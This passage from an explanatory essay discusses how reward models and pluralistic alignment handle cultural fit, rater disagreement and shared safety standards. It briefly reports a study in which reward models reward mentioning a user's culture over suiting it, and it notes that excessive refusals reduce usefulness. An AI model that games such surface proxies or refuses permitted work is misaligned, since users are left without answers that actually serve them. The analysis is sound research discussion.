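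Reward models can also favor responses that mention a culture over responses that suit it. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could pick the culturally appropriate response out of four, for ten cultures. The best model was right 76.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the models did worst on values. But most of them relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on the ideas that made a response appropriate. A language model trained with such scores might learn to mention a user's culture more often without serving that user any better.

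### The case for a shared standard

Some disagreements need a common rule. A user's preference for lists affects only her own answers, but if she wants help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, other people would bear the harm, so her preference can't settle the matter. Sorensen and colleagues therefore support steering only within an acceptable range. Halpern and colleagues accept that people may share a standard on safety, and say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested topics. They add that too many refusals make a system less useful, and that even a neutral answer can be biased in how it frames a question.

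Some recorded disagreement doesn't reflect preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers must establish whether raters' responses are preferences before deciding how to combine them. Otherwise, methods that preserve disagreement can also preserve mistakes. In the earlier example, a pairwise-calibrated set would give B's supporters 30% of the weight because B got 30% of the votes, even though only 17% of people usually preferred it. MaxMin-RLHF could devote a whole group to raters who had misread the instructions in the same way.

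A shared standard also has practical advantages. It draws on everyone's choices, so it needs little from any one person, and outsiders can check a single set of scores more easily than millions of personal ones. Users who dislike lists can still type "no lists", which is quicker than making dozens of choices for a system to learn from. This works only if they know what to ask for and the model can comply. Sorensen and colleagues warn that training can tie a model so closely to one perspective that it no longer serves people who don't share it.

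Even when everyone accepts the need for a common rule, someone has to choose it. In DICES-350, when the safety experts and the majority of raters disagreed, the experts were usually stricter. A single standard could follow either group, and averaging their labels wouldn't settle which should decide.
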